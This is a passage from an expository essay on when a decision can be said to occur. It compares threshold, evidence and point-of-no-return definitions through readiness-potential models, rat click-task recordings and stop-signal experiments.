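In Schurger and colleagues' model, the push and the noise act together throughout. Their description suggests two stages, in which the push brings activity close to the threshold and a random fluctuation later carries it over. When Bogler and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials with the published settings, 52.7 per cent crossed the threshold within 5 seconds, before the average had fully levelled off. On long trials, *x* often fell well away from the threshold and had to climb again.

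Bogler and colleagues also added up the contributions to *x* by the time of the crossing. The push had added 0.7 on average and the noise approximately zero, while the leak had removed enough to leave *x* at the threshold of 0.298. They compare the push to a strong person leaning on a stuck door and the noise to a weak person rattling it. The door opens only when both act, but the strong person supplies most of the force.

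The noise's total averages zero for any size of push, provided that every trial runs until *x* crosses the threshold, because at every step the noise is as likely to lower *x* as to raise it, whatever has happened before. But the total differs greatly between trials. On short trials the noise helps *x* towards the threshold, and on long ones it mostly holds *x* back. Since the push is identical on every trial, the noise accounts for all the variation in when the movement occurs.

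The push and the noise therefore correspond to different decisions in Libet's task. The push resembles the student's standing intention to flex at some point in the trial, but it cannot explain why she flexed after four seconds on one trial and nine on the next. Bogler and colleagues suggest that the push could represent a gradually building intention to move. Even if they are right, that intention would start building at the beginning of the trial, so it would not support the claim that, about half a second before the movement, the brain decides to move now.

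Their analysis suggests another test of the model. With a push this strong, *x* should rise steeply in the first few seconds of every trial, whether the person moves early or late. Researchers could look for this rise by aligning recordings to the start of the trial instead of to the movement.

### When the outcome was fixed and when the threshold was crossed

Bogler and colleagues then showed that a model with no fluctuations during the trial, the linear ballistic accumulator, can produce similar results. At the start of each trial, the computer randomly draws a starting level between 0 and 4,000 and a slope from a bell curve. The decision variable then follows a straight line to a threshold at 6,000.

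Suppose that on one trial the starting level is 2,400 and the slope is 0.8 per millisecond. The line has 3,600 left to climb, which takes 3,600/0.8 = 4,500 ms. With a motor delay of 150 ms, the trial goes like this:

| Time in the trial | Decision variable | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2,400 | The starting level and slope are set, which fixes the time of the movement |
| 2 s | 4,000 | The person is still waiting |
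| 4 s | 5,600 | The person is still waiting |
| 4.5 s | 6,000 | The decision variable crosses the threshold |
| 4.65 s | – | The person presses the button |

At the start of the trial, anyone who knew the first two numbers could have calculated when the press would occur. So the outcome was fixed at 0 seconds, but the threshold was crossed at 4.5 seconds. The leaky accumulator has no such gap, as long as the noise is genuinely random, because further noise can still delay the movement at any point before the crossing.

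Bogler and colleagues call the ballistic model an "early decision" model because everything is determined at the start of the trial. Under Schurger's rule, in which a decision occurs when the threshold is crossed, the ballistic model is also a late-decision model, with the decision 150 ms before the press. The two groups could agree on every detail of a ballistic trial and still date the decision 4.5 seconds apart.

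If a decision occurs when its outcome is fixed, a simulated decision can occur before the simulation begins. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, explains that his program generated all the noise for a run in advance and then stepped through it. The time of each crossing was therefore fixed before the run began, as in the ballistic model, even though the program used the equation for a leaky accumulator. The time of a person's movement may likewise have been fixed long before the trial, if apparently random fluctuations in nerve cells follow from earlier physical causes. Bogler and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on whether the noise is truly random or only unpredictable to us, which may be very hard to find out.

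A fixed outcome is also not enough for a decision. Someone who has drunk three cups of tea may be bound to leave a long meeting before it ends, without having thought about leaving yet. A decision requires the person to settle the question, but the starting level and slope in the ballistic model could represent either a plan to move at a certain time or just how restless the person was.

The ballistic model also accounts for the click experiment. The closer the line is to the threshold when the click sounds, the sooner it gets there, so faster responses should follow more negative voltages. The experiment therefore supports a build-up to a threshold, but does not specifically support a random one.

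In their ballistic model, Bogler and colleagues drew the slopes from a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so about 31 per cent of the slopes are negative. On those trials the line would never reach the threshold, but people do eventually press. Different settings can fix this, so the problem is with their version rather than with ballistic models in general.

### Replies and later versions

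Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) came closest to a direct reply in *Probing for intentions*. They asked 24 people to wait about 3 seconds and then press a key whenever they liked. If a tone sounded first, participants had to hold back the movement and say whether they had already been preparing it. Among the 20 people whose EEG showed a readiness potential, the average voltage just before the tone was about the same whether they answered yes or no.

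Gavenas and colleagues then simulated this experiment with a classic model and with the leaky and ballistic accumulators. In the classic model, an unconscious decision switches on a strong input, which drives activity to the threshold in about a second. They gave the ballistic model steeper slopes, which were rarely negative, and added a 2.5-second delay, because the average would otherwise have been a straight line.

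The classic and ballistic models both predicted that voltage before the tone would differ between "yes" and "no" trials, but the researchers did not find a difference. The ballistic model predicted one because a line that climbs steeply after the tone was also climbing steeply before it. The leaky accumulator matched the recordings, but only on the assumption that people based their answers on whether activity rose or fell just after the tone. In that model, the direction of the next fluctuation depends very little on earlier activity.

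This would be strong evidence against the ballistic model if people's answers depended on the RP. But the answers may have depended on something else, such as beta power, the strength of a brain rhythm over the motor cortex that weakens before movement. When the researchers assigned the answers at random, regardless of the RP, every model predicted no difference. The researchers think the answers more likely depended on a signal other than the RP, so the experiment leaves the choice between the leaky and ballistic models largely open.

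Schurger revised the leaky model in 2018, replacing its independent random steps with noise dominated by slow fluctuations, which is closer to what researchers record from brains. He also proposed that the RP reflects the noise entering the accumulator, not the total building up inside it. After a long wait, the early part of the RP should be weaker if it reflects the incoming noise, but stronger if it reflects the accumulated total.

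When Schurger reanalysed the data from 2012, he found that it was weaker, but Gavenas and colleagues did not find this difference in their own data. If the RP does reflect the input, the decision variable is not visible in the RP, and researchers have to infer the crossing from a quantity that scalp electrodes may not detect.

The best-fitting settings also allowed the push to trigger a movement without noise. With a push of 0.1 and a leak of 0.6, the noise-free decision variable would cross the new threshold of 0.1256 after about 2.3 seconds and level off at 0.167. Noise still determines when the movement happens. The late-decision account therefore does not depend on the central claim of 2012, that people move when a random fluctuation carries activity over a threshold it would not otherwise reach.

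Other researchers have changed the noise or the push. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) allowed the noise to shrink during a trial. According to the 2021 review by Schurger and colleagues, this could explain why recordings become more alike across trials before self-initiated movements, and faster than before prompted ones. The review offers this explanation as a way to keep the late-decision account, but a steady reduction in noise might also be a sign that the brain is preparing to move.

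In the newest version of the threshold model, the push toward the threshold depends on what the person plans to do. Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2026), in *Distinct motor preparatory signals correlate with coarse vs fine control*, had 25 people learn when to press a key to harvest an imaginary plant. The best time ranged from 2.25 to 7.25 seconds after planting, and earning rewards required more precise timing in some blocks than in others. Beta power started lower when people were going to act sooner, but fell to the same level by the time they pressed, however long they had waited. The readiness potential (RP) did not vary with the average wait, but became steeper once people had formed a precise plan.

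Seghezzi and colleagues suggest that beta power shows how far motor preparation is from a fixed threshold, while the RP reflects an input that a timing plan can strengthen. Their results show that the slope of an RP can depend on a plan, but not that Libet's students followed one, because Seghezzi's participants had a reason to act at a particular time and Libet's did not. If a plan did shape the build-up, the person would have decided when to act before the threshold was crossed, and the crossing would carry out that decision.

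Stefan Schmidt and colleagues proposed in 2016 that the RP could arise without an accumulator. Voltage waves with cycles longer than ten seconds constantly pass through the cortex. If people are more likely to move during the negative part of a wave, a movement-locked average will contain more negative than positive stretches and slope downwards. In a 2021 review, Schurger and colleagues group this proposal with the accumulator as a late-decision account, because in both the RP reflects ongoing fluctuations and not preparation for a particular movement.

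However, Schmidt's proposal explains the ramp without specifying a threshold, so it has no crossing that could count as the decision. A favourable wave only makes movement more likely. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* describes a similar view in which fluctuations influence when a person consciously decides to act. The decision is then a separate event from the fluctuations, and researchers would need another way to time it.

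### What is measured and what is stipulated

Researchers in these experiments measured waiting times, averaged voltages, responses to clicks and changes in brain rhythms, but they did not observe a threshold crossing. Bogler and colleagues point out that no one has directly measured the fluctuations that are supposed to produce the RP either. Researchers infer the decision variable and its threshold from how well a model reproduces the data, and models with quite different internal workings reproduce much of the same data.

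Calling the threshold crossing "the decision" is a further choice, and Schurger and colleagues present it as one. They suggest "reserving the term 'decision'" for the commitment reached when activity crosses the threshold. A person is committed, in their sense, once the movement will follow unless something stops it. They compare the crossing to tipping the first in a row of dominoes, which will all fall unless someone quickly removes one further along. A committed person can therefore still cancel the movement.

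It is reasonable to define the decision as the threshold crossing because this matches the use of "decision" in research on perceptual choice and excludes the many fluctuations that approach the threshold and then fade. The crossing distinguishes build-ups that lead to movement from those that do not. If a nearly identical build-up can occur without a movement afterwards, it is misleading to say that the brain had already decided to move when the build-up began.

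It is less clear that the crossing settles a question, as a decision does on Mele's account. Schurger and colleagues say that people achieve the goal of moving soon by raising activity towards the threshold, and that no goal-directed operation then determines the exact moment. For a student who had already adopted a policy of flexing when the urge came, the crossing would only put that policy into effect. For a student who was still wondering whether to act on the urge, the crossing is a better candidate for the decision, provided it also ends her uncertainty. The equation contains no term for uncertainty, so the model is the same for both students.

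## The moment evidence stops counting as the decision

Once someone has settled a question, new information about it usually stops changing their answer. Under the evidence definition, a person or animal has made a decision once further evidence for or against an option no longer affects their choice.

In many accumulator models of perceptual choice, evidence stops counting when the running total reaches a threshold. Researchers can also look for this moment without assuming a threshold, by varying the evidence at different times and seeing which variations alter the choice. They have to combine many trials, because a single trial can't show whether a given piece of evidence mattered. If commitment comes at different times on different trials, the combined influence of the evidence will fade gradually, even if it ends abruptly on each trial. To see the abrupt end, researchers need a commitment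 time for each trial.

### Rats that count clicks

*Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carlos Brody's laboratory at Princeton, presents a way to estimate when evidence stops counting toward a decision. Rats learned to judge which of two loudspeakers played more clicks. A rat began a trial by putting its nose into a central port and had to keep it there for 1.5 seconds. After a delay of 0.5 to 1.3 seconds, clicks came from the left and right at random times, about 40 a second in total, until the 1.5 seconds were up. The average split between the two sides ranged from 39 to 1 on the easiest trials to 26 to 14 on the hardest. The rat then turned to a port on one side and received water if that side had played more clicks.

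The task is useful because the researchers knew at every moment exactly what evidence the rat had heard, and because the rat could make up its mind long before it was allowed to move.

Luo and colleagues implanted thin probes in 12 rats and recorded from an average of 318 neurons per probe in each session. The probes covered six connected regions of the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex with roles in thought and movement. A machine-learning program then looked for a few changing quantities that could account for the firing of all the neurons at once, and two were enough. If **z** stands for these quantities and **u** for the clicks, the program estimated a function *F* in

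d**z**/d*t* = *F*(**z**, **u**) + noise

Without a click, the activity **z** changes on its own by *F*(**z**, 0). A click adds *F*(**z**, **u**) − *F*(**z**, 0) to that change. Because the clicks came at random, the recordings included many gaps for estimating the first term and many clicks for estimating the second.

Early in a trial, the clicks mainly drove changes in the rats' neural activity. Later, the activity kept changing on its own, and the clicks hardly affected it. Similarly, gusts of wind push a ball around on a nearly flat hilltop until it rolls far enough down one side for the slope to take over. The neural activity also changed direction at this point, turning roughly at right angles to its earlier path, which means that a different pattern across the neurons now distinguished left from right.

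To time the shift, Luo and colleagues built a simpler model, an accumulator with one threshold for each side. When the total reaches a threshold, it stays there, and the weight that relates each neuron to the total switches to a second value. A neuron whose weight went from zero to a large value would carry no information about the choice until the shift, and then suddenly carry a lot.

The researchers used the clicks, the firing of the neurons and the rat's choice to calculate the probability, at each moment of a trial, that the total had already reached a threshold. They took the moment when this probability passed 0.8 as the inferred commitment time. They could identify this time on about 35 per cent of trials. It varied widely from trial to trial and sometimes came more than a second before the rat moved.

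The other 65 per cent of trials are a problem for the evidence definition, because the rats chose a side on those too. On some of them, a rat may have committed without the recorded neurons showing it clearly. But in the model, the total can also stay between the thresholds until the clicks end, and the choice then depends on whether the total is above or below zero. In that case evidence stops affecting the choice only because the clicks have run out, and the definition does not specify how long after the last click the rat decided.

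### Testing the inferred time

If the inferred times mark commitment, only clicks before them should affect the choice. Luo and colleagues tested this on the 9,397 of 55,057 trials in which clicks played for at least 0.2 seconds both before and after the inferred time. At each moment, the number of clicks on each side differed slightly, by chance, from what the average rate predicted. The researchers measured how strongly these deviations influenced which way the rat turned.

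Before the inferred time of commitment, extra clicks on the right made a right turn more likely. After it, their influence dropped abruptly to about zero. When the researchers aligned the trials on the start of the clicks instead, the drop disappeared and the curve was smooth, as expected if rats commit at different times on different trials.

Two other results fit the same interpretation. The researchers found commitment times more often when the evidence was strong, and the rats were less accurate on trials without a commitment time.

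In the same recordings, activity related to the coming movement began well before the inferred commitment, often before the first click. Luo and colleagues attribute this early activity to biases from previous trials. Under the onset definition, then, a rat would often have decided which way to turn before it heard any evidence, although the clicks still influenced its choice.

The predictability definition leads to another answer. In the follow-up study *Brain-wide coordination of internal signals during decision-making*, Bondy, Charlton and colleagues (2025) recorded from up to 20 brain regions at once in three rats doing the same task. They could predict the rats' choices better than chance from every region they analysed, and the predictions improved gradually during each trial.

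| Rule for timing the decision | What marks it in the click task | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The first activity related to the coming movement | Often before the first click |
| Predictability | The choice becomes predictable better than chance | While the clicks can still change the choice |
| Evidence | The clicks stop affecting the choice | At varying times, sometimes over a second before the movement |
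| Start of the response | The rat leaves the central port | After the clicks have ended |

Many studies of perceptual choice use the last of these rules. They train animals to respond as soon as they decide, then treat the start of the response as the moment of commitment. Luo's results show that this can be a poor estimate when the animal has to wait to respond.

### Whether the test is circular

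Luo and colleagues calculated the commitment time partly from the clicks and the choice, then used it to test how the clicks affected the choice. They had also built their model so that clicks no longer affect the choice after commitment. The test might therefore have been bound to succeed.

A hypothetical rat counts every click to the end and turns towards the side with more. On each trial, an analyst marks the commitment at the moment when the chosen side first leads by five clicks. The click at that moment must have come from the chosen side, because it brought the lead to five, and most of the clicks shortly before it will have too. The marking rule constrains later clicks much less. A simple comparison of clicks with choices would therefore suggest that the evidence lost most of its influence at the mark, even though the rat counted every click.

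There are reasons to think that the drop in the real experiment was not just a product of the calculation. Clicks and choices alone gave only a rough estimate of the commitment time, and adding the neurons made it far more precise. The program that first revealed the shift did not use the choices at all. Luo and colleagues also ran the analysis with commitment times shuffled among trials. This control can show whether a drop depends on matching each time to its own trial. It does not rule out circularity, because shuffling would also destroy a drop that the calculation had created.

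The study by Bondy and colleagues comes closer to answering the objection. They left the choice out when they estimated the commitment time on each trial. Using neurons in the primary motor cortex, they still found that the influence of the clicks ended abruptly. In some sessions they also repeated the same 54 click sequences. Among trials with the same clicks and the same choice, the inferred commitment time still varied widely, and the times inferred from different brain regions tended to vary together. Identical clicks and choices cannot explain that variation, so the estimates must reflect something in the neurons.

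But the clicks still entered the calculation, and Bondy and colleagues did not consistently find the abrupt end when they used neurons from other regions. A cleaner experiment would detect the shift from the neurons alone while the rat was still listening, and add extra clicks on one side before or after it. If the extra clicks changed the rat's choice only when they came before the shift, the circularity objection would fail.

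### Where the definition came from

In the Simons Foundation's *Scientists Pinpoint the Moment of Decision in the Rat Brain*, Kim recalls how the researchers came to link the shift with deciding. They stared at the pattern and wondered what it meant that the activity "stops being sensitive to inputs". Then they asked when that happens to someone forming a decision. Kim answered, "It's when you've made up your mind."

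The recordings revealed the shift, but the researchers called it a decision because of what they already thought deciding was. Their idea has more support than a convenient label would have, because it led to a new prediction about behaviour, which they tested. The test established that evidence stopped counting at about the inferred time, but whether deciding consists in this is a separate question that more click experiments would not answer.

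Losing sensitivity to evidence is not enough for a decision. Someone who falls asleep during a debate is no longer influenced by the speakers but has not decided how to vote. Luo's rats provide stronger evidence of a decision, because their neural activity after the shift favoured one side and they then chose more accurately than on trials without a detected shift.

A decision also does not have to be immune to all later evidence. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to take the train on Friday, then hears on Thursday that the drivers are on strike and books a coach. She still made a decision on Monday, even though strong enough evidence later changed it.

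A more sensible definition requires only that the person has stopped responding to ordinary evidence of the kind they had been weighing. Luo's test can't support more than that, because the underlying click rates stayed the same throughout a trial, so the evidence after commitment varied only by chance. The experimenters did not wait for a rat to commit to the left and then play a burst of clicks almost entirely from the right.

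### Changes of mind

In 2009 Resulaj and colleagues asked people to judge the direction of moving dots and report it by moving a handle to one of two targets. The dots vanished as soon as the hand began to move, but people still sometimes changed course on the way, usually correcting a mistake. Resulaj and colleagues explained that evidence takes time to pass through the brain, so people were still processing the last dots they had seen after their hand started moving.

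The phrase "further evidence" is ambiguous in these cases. If it means evidence that has yet to reach the senses, people who changed course reversed a completed decision, because no new evidence arrived after the hand moved. If it means evidence that has yet to affect the choice, they had not decided when they started to move. Evidence takes only a few hundred milliseconds to affect the choice after it reaches the senses, but the dispute over Libet's experiment is about intervals of that size.

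*Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* (Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues, 2025) studied changes of mind with electrodes implanted in the brains of 24 people with epilepsy. The participants watched moving dots, used a mouse to click a circle on the left or right, and then rated their confidence. The dots stayed on the screen while they responded. The researchers took the first movement of the mouse as the time of the decision, and a change in its path as a change of mind. On average, the mouse started to move after 1.43 seconds and the click came after 2.89 seconds, which left participants time to reconsider.

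Goueytes and colleagues fitted models in which evidence either stopped accumulating at the first movement or continued to accumulate afterwards. The models with continued accumulation did better for 13 of the 15 people modelled. The recordings also supported continued accumulation. Activity in the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, was most closely related to decision time before the mouse moved, while activity in the insula, a region folded deep within the cortex, was most closely related to it afterwards.

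In these experiments, people started to act while evidence could still change their answer. Some of Luo's rats stopped using the evidence more than a second before they acted. The start of a movement can therefore come too early or too late to mark commitment, depending on the task.

The threshold and evidence definitions can also give different counts of decisions. In the model that Goueytes and colleagues used, a threshold crossing triggers the first movement, and evidence keeps accumulating afterward. Someone who then changes course has decided twice under the threshold definition, but only once under a strict reading of the evidence definition, when they finally stopped responding to the dots. The choice of definition would not change predictions about where the mouse goes.

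Evidence can also continue to affect a participant's confidence without changing their choice. A participant who keeps moving towards the left circle may become less sure that left is correct. By the test used here, this participant is committed, although their brain is still using the evidence to judge how likely they are to be right.

Brody suggested to the Simons Foundation that changing one's mind means returning to the earlier state in which the brain is receptive to input. Commitment would then be a state that people can enter and leave, which avoids the odd result about the train: the woman with the ticket really decided on Monday and decided again on Thursday. This could be tested, because clicks should regain their influence on an animal's neurons before it reverses a choice it had committed to. Brody has said that he wants to study this, but the rat experiment did not include such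 reversals.

### Whether one brain has one commitment time

If different parts of the brain stop responding to evidence at different times, a single animal could have several decision times even under one definition. DePasquale, Brody and colleagues (2024), in *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions*, fitted separate accumulator models to three regions in rats doing a similar click task. Activity in the anterior dorsal striatum fitted an almost perfect running total, in which early and late clicks counted about equally. It also often switched between favouring left and right during a trial. Activity in the frontal orienting fields, a region of frontal cortex, depended more on early clicks than late ones and switched sides less.

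DePasquale and colleagues measured which choice a region's activity favoured at each moment. A switch in the favoured choice need not mean that the rat changed its mind, since the rat had usually not acted on any of these provisional preferences. The comparison between the two regions is also limited because the recordings came from different rats, so some of the difference could reflect variation between the animals. Another limitation is that the researchers never recorded more than five of the neurons they analysed at the same time.

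The model for the frontal orienting fields poses a more basic problem for the definition, because later clicks count for less than earlier ones but there is no moment at which clicks stop counting. The model includes a term that makes the total grow in whichever direction it already leans, at a rate *λ*. Until the total reaches a threshold, the effect of a click is multiplied by e^(*λt*) over the following *t* seconds. If *λ* were 2 per second, a click heard half a second before the end would count 2.7 times as much as one heard at the end, and a click heard one second before would count 7.4 times as much. A researcher would have to choose a cut-off, as with the exponential form of the readiness potential (RP).

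Bondy's simultaneous recordings suggest that the regions are more unified than this. Even when the clicks and the choice were the same, the activity favouring left or right varied from trial to trial, and it tended to vary together across regions. One shared pattern accounted for 40 per cent of this variation, 3.8 times as much as the next pattern. Bondy and colleagues conclude that the regions take part in a single computation. The motor cortex, the neighbouring dorsomedial frontal cortex and the anterior dorsal striatum led the others by about 50 ms.

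According to The Transmitter's *Widely distributed brain areas sync to orchestrate decisions in rodents*, the correlations between regions vanished after the inferred commitment, and predictions of the choice stopped improving. The shift appeared earliest in the primary motor cortex, and Brody suggests that this may be where forming a decision ends and carrying it out begins. In the same article, Matteo Carandini, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, points out that it covered only three rats and that they may have made small, unnoticed movements. If a rat tenses or shifts its tail when it commits, part of the brain-wide change could come from the movement.

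On present evidence, differences between brain regions make the time of a rat's commitment to a choice uncertain by tens of milliseconds, much less than the second or more that can pass between commitment and movement.

### Ramps and steps

A sudden jump in a neuron's firing would be a good candidate for the moment of decision, because researchers would not have to infer a threshold. Neuroscientists have therefore argued about whether the firing of single neurons ramps up gradually during a decision or steps from one level to another. As with the RP, averaged recordings cannot settle this question.

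In 2015, Latimer and colleagues reported in *Science* that the activity of neurons in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, changed in discrete steps on single trials. A 2019 paper by Zoltowski, Latimer and others described both stepping and a more flexible kind of ramping in neurons from the same area. *Single-trial latent neural population dynamics in frontal eye field during decisions* examined a whole population in another region and supports the gradual account. Its statistical model could divide each trial into any number of distinct states. If the population had stepped, the model should have needed only a few states with sharp jumps between them, but the best fit had many states and smooth transitions.

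Luo and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. When they aligned the recordings on the inferred commitment time, they found both shapes among neurons that were taking part in the same decisions:

| Neurons | Number | Typical firing around commitment |
|---|---|---|
| About equally involved before and after commitment | 1,116 | Ramps up, then levels off |
| More involved after commitment | 414 | Steps up |
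| More involved before commitment | 1,529 | Ramps up, then declines |

The researchers sorted the neurons using weights from their own model, so some difference between the groups was inevitable. But they found the same three shapes when they analysed all the neurons without sorting them. If this is right, a researcher recording from a stepping neuron could describe a decision as sudden, while another recording from a ramping neuron could describe the same decision as gradual. Neither could tell from the shape of one neuron's firing who was right about the animal.

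The shift across the whole population took a few tens of milliseconds, according to the Simons Foundation's account. This is some of the best evidence so far that at least one kind of decision has a fairly definite time. That decision is about which way to turn, though. If a rat commits to the left a second before it can move, its intention is closer to distal than proximal, and it still has to start the movement.

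### What brings the weighing to an end

Recordings can show that evidence stopped affecting a decision without showing what made it stop. Stine, Trautmann and colleagues investigated the cause in *A neural mechanism for the termination of perceptual decisions* (2022; full study published in 2023). They studied a monkey that reported the direction of moving dots with an eye movement as soon as it had decided. They recorded from the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex where activity builds up with the evidence, and from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals from this parietal area and helps control eye movements.

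On single trials, the parietal activity drifted up and down as an accumulator would. The colliculus was mostly quiet, then produced a burst just before the eye moved. Smaller bursts sometimes came earlier, and no eye movement followed them. Stine and colleagues proposed that a threshold mechanism produces the bursts and ends the decision.

The researchers then inactivated a small part of the colliculus. The monkey chose the side opposite the inactivation less often and took longer when it did, but it discriminated the directions better overall. A higher threshold for that side would have all of these effects, because the monkey would need more evidence before choosing it. The parietal build-up also lasted longer, so the inactivation had extended the period over which the monkey weighed evidence. This supports a role for the colliculus in ending decisions more strongly than the timing of its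 burst does.

In this task the monkey decided and moved at almost the same time, so the burst could be part of the command to move the eye as well as the end of the decision. The smaller bursts also mean that researchers can't define commitment as a burst without specifying how large it must be.

The amount of evidence needed for a decision depends on what is at stake. In *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026) tested this in three online experiments with 60 people each. Participants watched a pigeon take five random steps a second across the screen, tending to drift towards one of two piles of seeds. They could press a key at any time to predict which pile it would reach. Each block allowed 600 steps, so waiting made a choice more accurate but left fewer steps for other trials. The pigeon's position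 directly showed the accumulated evidence, which researchers normally have to infer.

Within a block, participants tended to respond when the pigeon had gone about the same distance from the centre. When errors began to cost four coins instead of nothing, they waited for it to go further, by a median of 8 per cent of the distance to the edge. They also let it go further in blocks where its movements were less informative. If the quality of the evidence changed at a known time within a trial, many of them changed the distance they waited for partway through, roughly in the direction that would earn more. They did not do this when the quality of the evidence varied unpredictably from one trial to the next.

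So two people watching the same pigeon take the same path could commit to a decision at different times because one had more to lose from a mistake. The amount of evidence needed for a decision isn't fixed, so a researcher could not work out when it occurred from the evidence alone.

Even in this unusually transparent task, Kalburge and colleagues had to estimate when people decided. People sometimes pressed "left" when the pigeon had just crossed to the right, presumably because they had decided before it crossed. For each participant and block, the researchers found the delay at which choices best matched the pigeon's earlier position, typically one or two steps (200 to 400 ms), and subtracted it from the response time to get the decision time. In effect, they dated the decision to the last position that seemed to count. Because this method uses the evidence definition to measure the decision,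 it cannot also test that definition. The pigeon moved only every 200 ms, so the estimates are also too coarse to resolve intervals as short as the one between W time and movement.

Libet's students had no evidence to weigh, such as clicks or dots, so the evidence definition can't be used to time their decisions. An experimenter could supply evidence, for example by signaling partway through Seghezzi and colleagues' imaginary plant task that the best moment to press had changed. If the signal came late enough, people would press at the original time anyway. That could mean they had already made up their minds, or only that the movement had gone too far to stop.

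## The point of no return as the decision

Under the point-of-no-return definition, a decision to move occurs when the person could no longer cancel the movement, even if they had a reason to. This excludes any build-up that the person can still call off. Researchers can test for this point directly by giving people a reason to stop and seeing whether they do. A person who ignores a late warning may have made up their mind, or their body may have gone too far to stop, and the definition treats these two cases as the same.

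### How stop-signal experiments work

In a stop-signal experiment, people respond as fast as they can to a go signal, but on some trials a stop signal follows and they must try to hold back. The standard explanation, which Logan and Cowan proposed in 1984, is a race between two processes. The go signal starts a process that leads to the movement, the stop signal starts one that blocks it, and the person moves only if the go process finishes first.

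A successful stop produces no event to time, so researchers must calculate how long stopping takes. Suppose the stop signal comes 250 ms after the go signal, and someone fails to stop on 40 per cent of these trials. On trials without a stop signal, the fastest 40 per cent of their responses come within 450 ms of the go signal. If the go process runs as usual on stop trials, the responses the person failed to stop were those due before 450 ms. The stop process must therefore have finished at about 450 ms, so stopping took about 200 ms, which is a typical result.

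This calculation does not work for self-initiated movements, because there is no go signal and researchers do not know when the person would have moved. Matsuhashi and Hallett dealt with this in 2008 by playing sounds at random times, so that some would coincide with an intention to move. A more efficient method is to detect the readiness potential (RP) as it develops and tell the person to stop at that moment.

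### A duel with a computer

*Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment* (Schultze-Kraft, 2016) describes an experiment of this kind, which a Berlin team also published that year as *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*. Twelve people took part, but two had RPs too small for the computer to detect, which left ten. Each trial began when a circle on a screen turned green. After waiting about 2 seconds, participants could press a pedal with their right foot whenever they liked, unless the circle turned red. They won a trial by pressing while the circle was green, and they earned more if they waited longer.

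The experiment had three stages. In the first, the circle turned red at random times. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish the 1.2 seconds of EEG before a movement from the 1.2 seconds before a trial began. In the second stage, the classifier checked the EEG every 10 ms and turned the circle red when it detected an RP, but participants did not know this. Before the third stage, the researchers told participants that the computer was trying to predict them and asked them to be unpredictable. On 40 per cent of trials in the last two stages, the computer recorded its prediction but left the circle green. The other trials ended as follows:

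| Outcome | Stage 1: random | Stage 2: computer, not told | Stage 3: computer, told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed before any red light | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed despite the red light | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Started to move after the red light, but did not press | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Showed no movement after the red light | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

Knowing about the computer did not help participants. Their RPs kept the same shape, and they won about as often as before.

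The 200 ms estimate comes from the timing of the red lights. When participants moved despite a red light, the light had almost always appeared less than 200 ms before the calf muscle became active, or after it did. On trials where the circle stayed green, the computer had often detected an RP more than 200 ms before muscle activity. If the start of the RP had made the movement unstoppable, some red lights shown that early should have failed to stop it. Almost none failed, so Schultze-Kraft concludes that people could cancel the movement until about 200 ms before it began.

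This inference depends on the trials in which a red light came on and participants showed no movement. They might have cancelled a movement on those trials, or the computer might have raised a false alarm while they were just waiting. The RP could not distinguish these possibilities, because the computer had picked these moments for their resemblance to an RP. The researchers therefore looked for a different sign of preparation, a weakening of certain brain rhythms before movement. A classifier trained on this sign was right 59 per cent of the time on the trials without movement, about 65 per cent on those with movement, and 50 per cent (chance) when the red light had come on at random. So participants had probably been preparing to move on at least some of the trials without movement.

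The participants may not have decided to move, though. On the late-decision account, a red light half a second before the expected movement would prevent a decision instead of cancelling one, and the recordings would look the same. Schultze-Kraft accepts this, calling the data "agnostic" about whether the decision came 1,000 or 200 ms before the movement.

### What the 200 milliseconds measure

Suppose the brain takes 175 ms to recognise the red light and block the movement, and the command to move takes another 25 ms to travel from the motor cortex to the calf. To stop the movement, the light has to appear at least 200 ms before muscle activity, even though the brain could have withheld the command until 25 ms before. For someone who takes 225 ms to react to the light, the point of no return would be 250 ms before muscle activity, even if they prepared the movement in the same way. If the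 point of no return is the decision, this person would have decided earlier only because they are slower to stop.

Schultze-Kraft also attributes the 200 ms to the time it takes to stop, but then concludes that the brain has a final stage in which it can no longer halt the movement. If stopping takes about 200 ms, the results can be explained without any such stage, apart from the short time a signal takes to travel from brain to muscle.

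*Why Clocks Do Not Provide the Only Measurement of Time* (2019) cites a different estimate from Matsuhashi and Hallett, who put the point of no return at about 130 ms before the action. They used sounds, and people generally react faster to sounds than to lights, so some of the difference may come from the signal rather than the movement. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review that includes the pedal experiment, says the point probably varies from trial to trial and may be impossible to identify on a single trial, in which case this definition can't date an individual decision.

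A magnetic pulse over the motor cortex makes a muscle twitch, and a larger twitch means that the pathway from the cortex to the muscle is more excitable. In self-initiated movements, excitability rises suddenly only about 100 ms before muscle activity. After a stop signal, it drops within about 150 ms. A red light 200 ms before muscle activity would therefore start to lower excitability about 50 ms before the activity, when the rise was already under way. This suggests that the brain can still be stopping a movement that it has begun to release. But excitability drops just as much after an equally noticeable signal that people have to ignore, so the early drop is not specific to stopping.

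Even muscle activity does not always mark a point of no return. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* describes trials in which people's muscles became active but they still stopped before moving visibly. In the paper's own experiment, movement followed only when the force on a sensor fell below a certain level. On that evidence, the point of no return is a level of activity that people reach at different times, sometimes after the muscle activity that Libet used as time zero.

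The definition must also specify which act the person can no longer cancel. In the pedal experiment, muscle activity began about 316 ms before the press on average, and participants sometimes started to move but stopped before pressing the pedal. The point of no return for starting to move therefore came earlier than the one for completing the press. If each marks a decision, participants who stopped partway had decided to move their foot but never decided to press the pedal, although pressing it was their only reason for moving.

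### Mele on decision times and the point of no return

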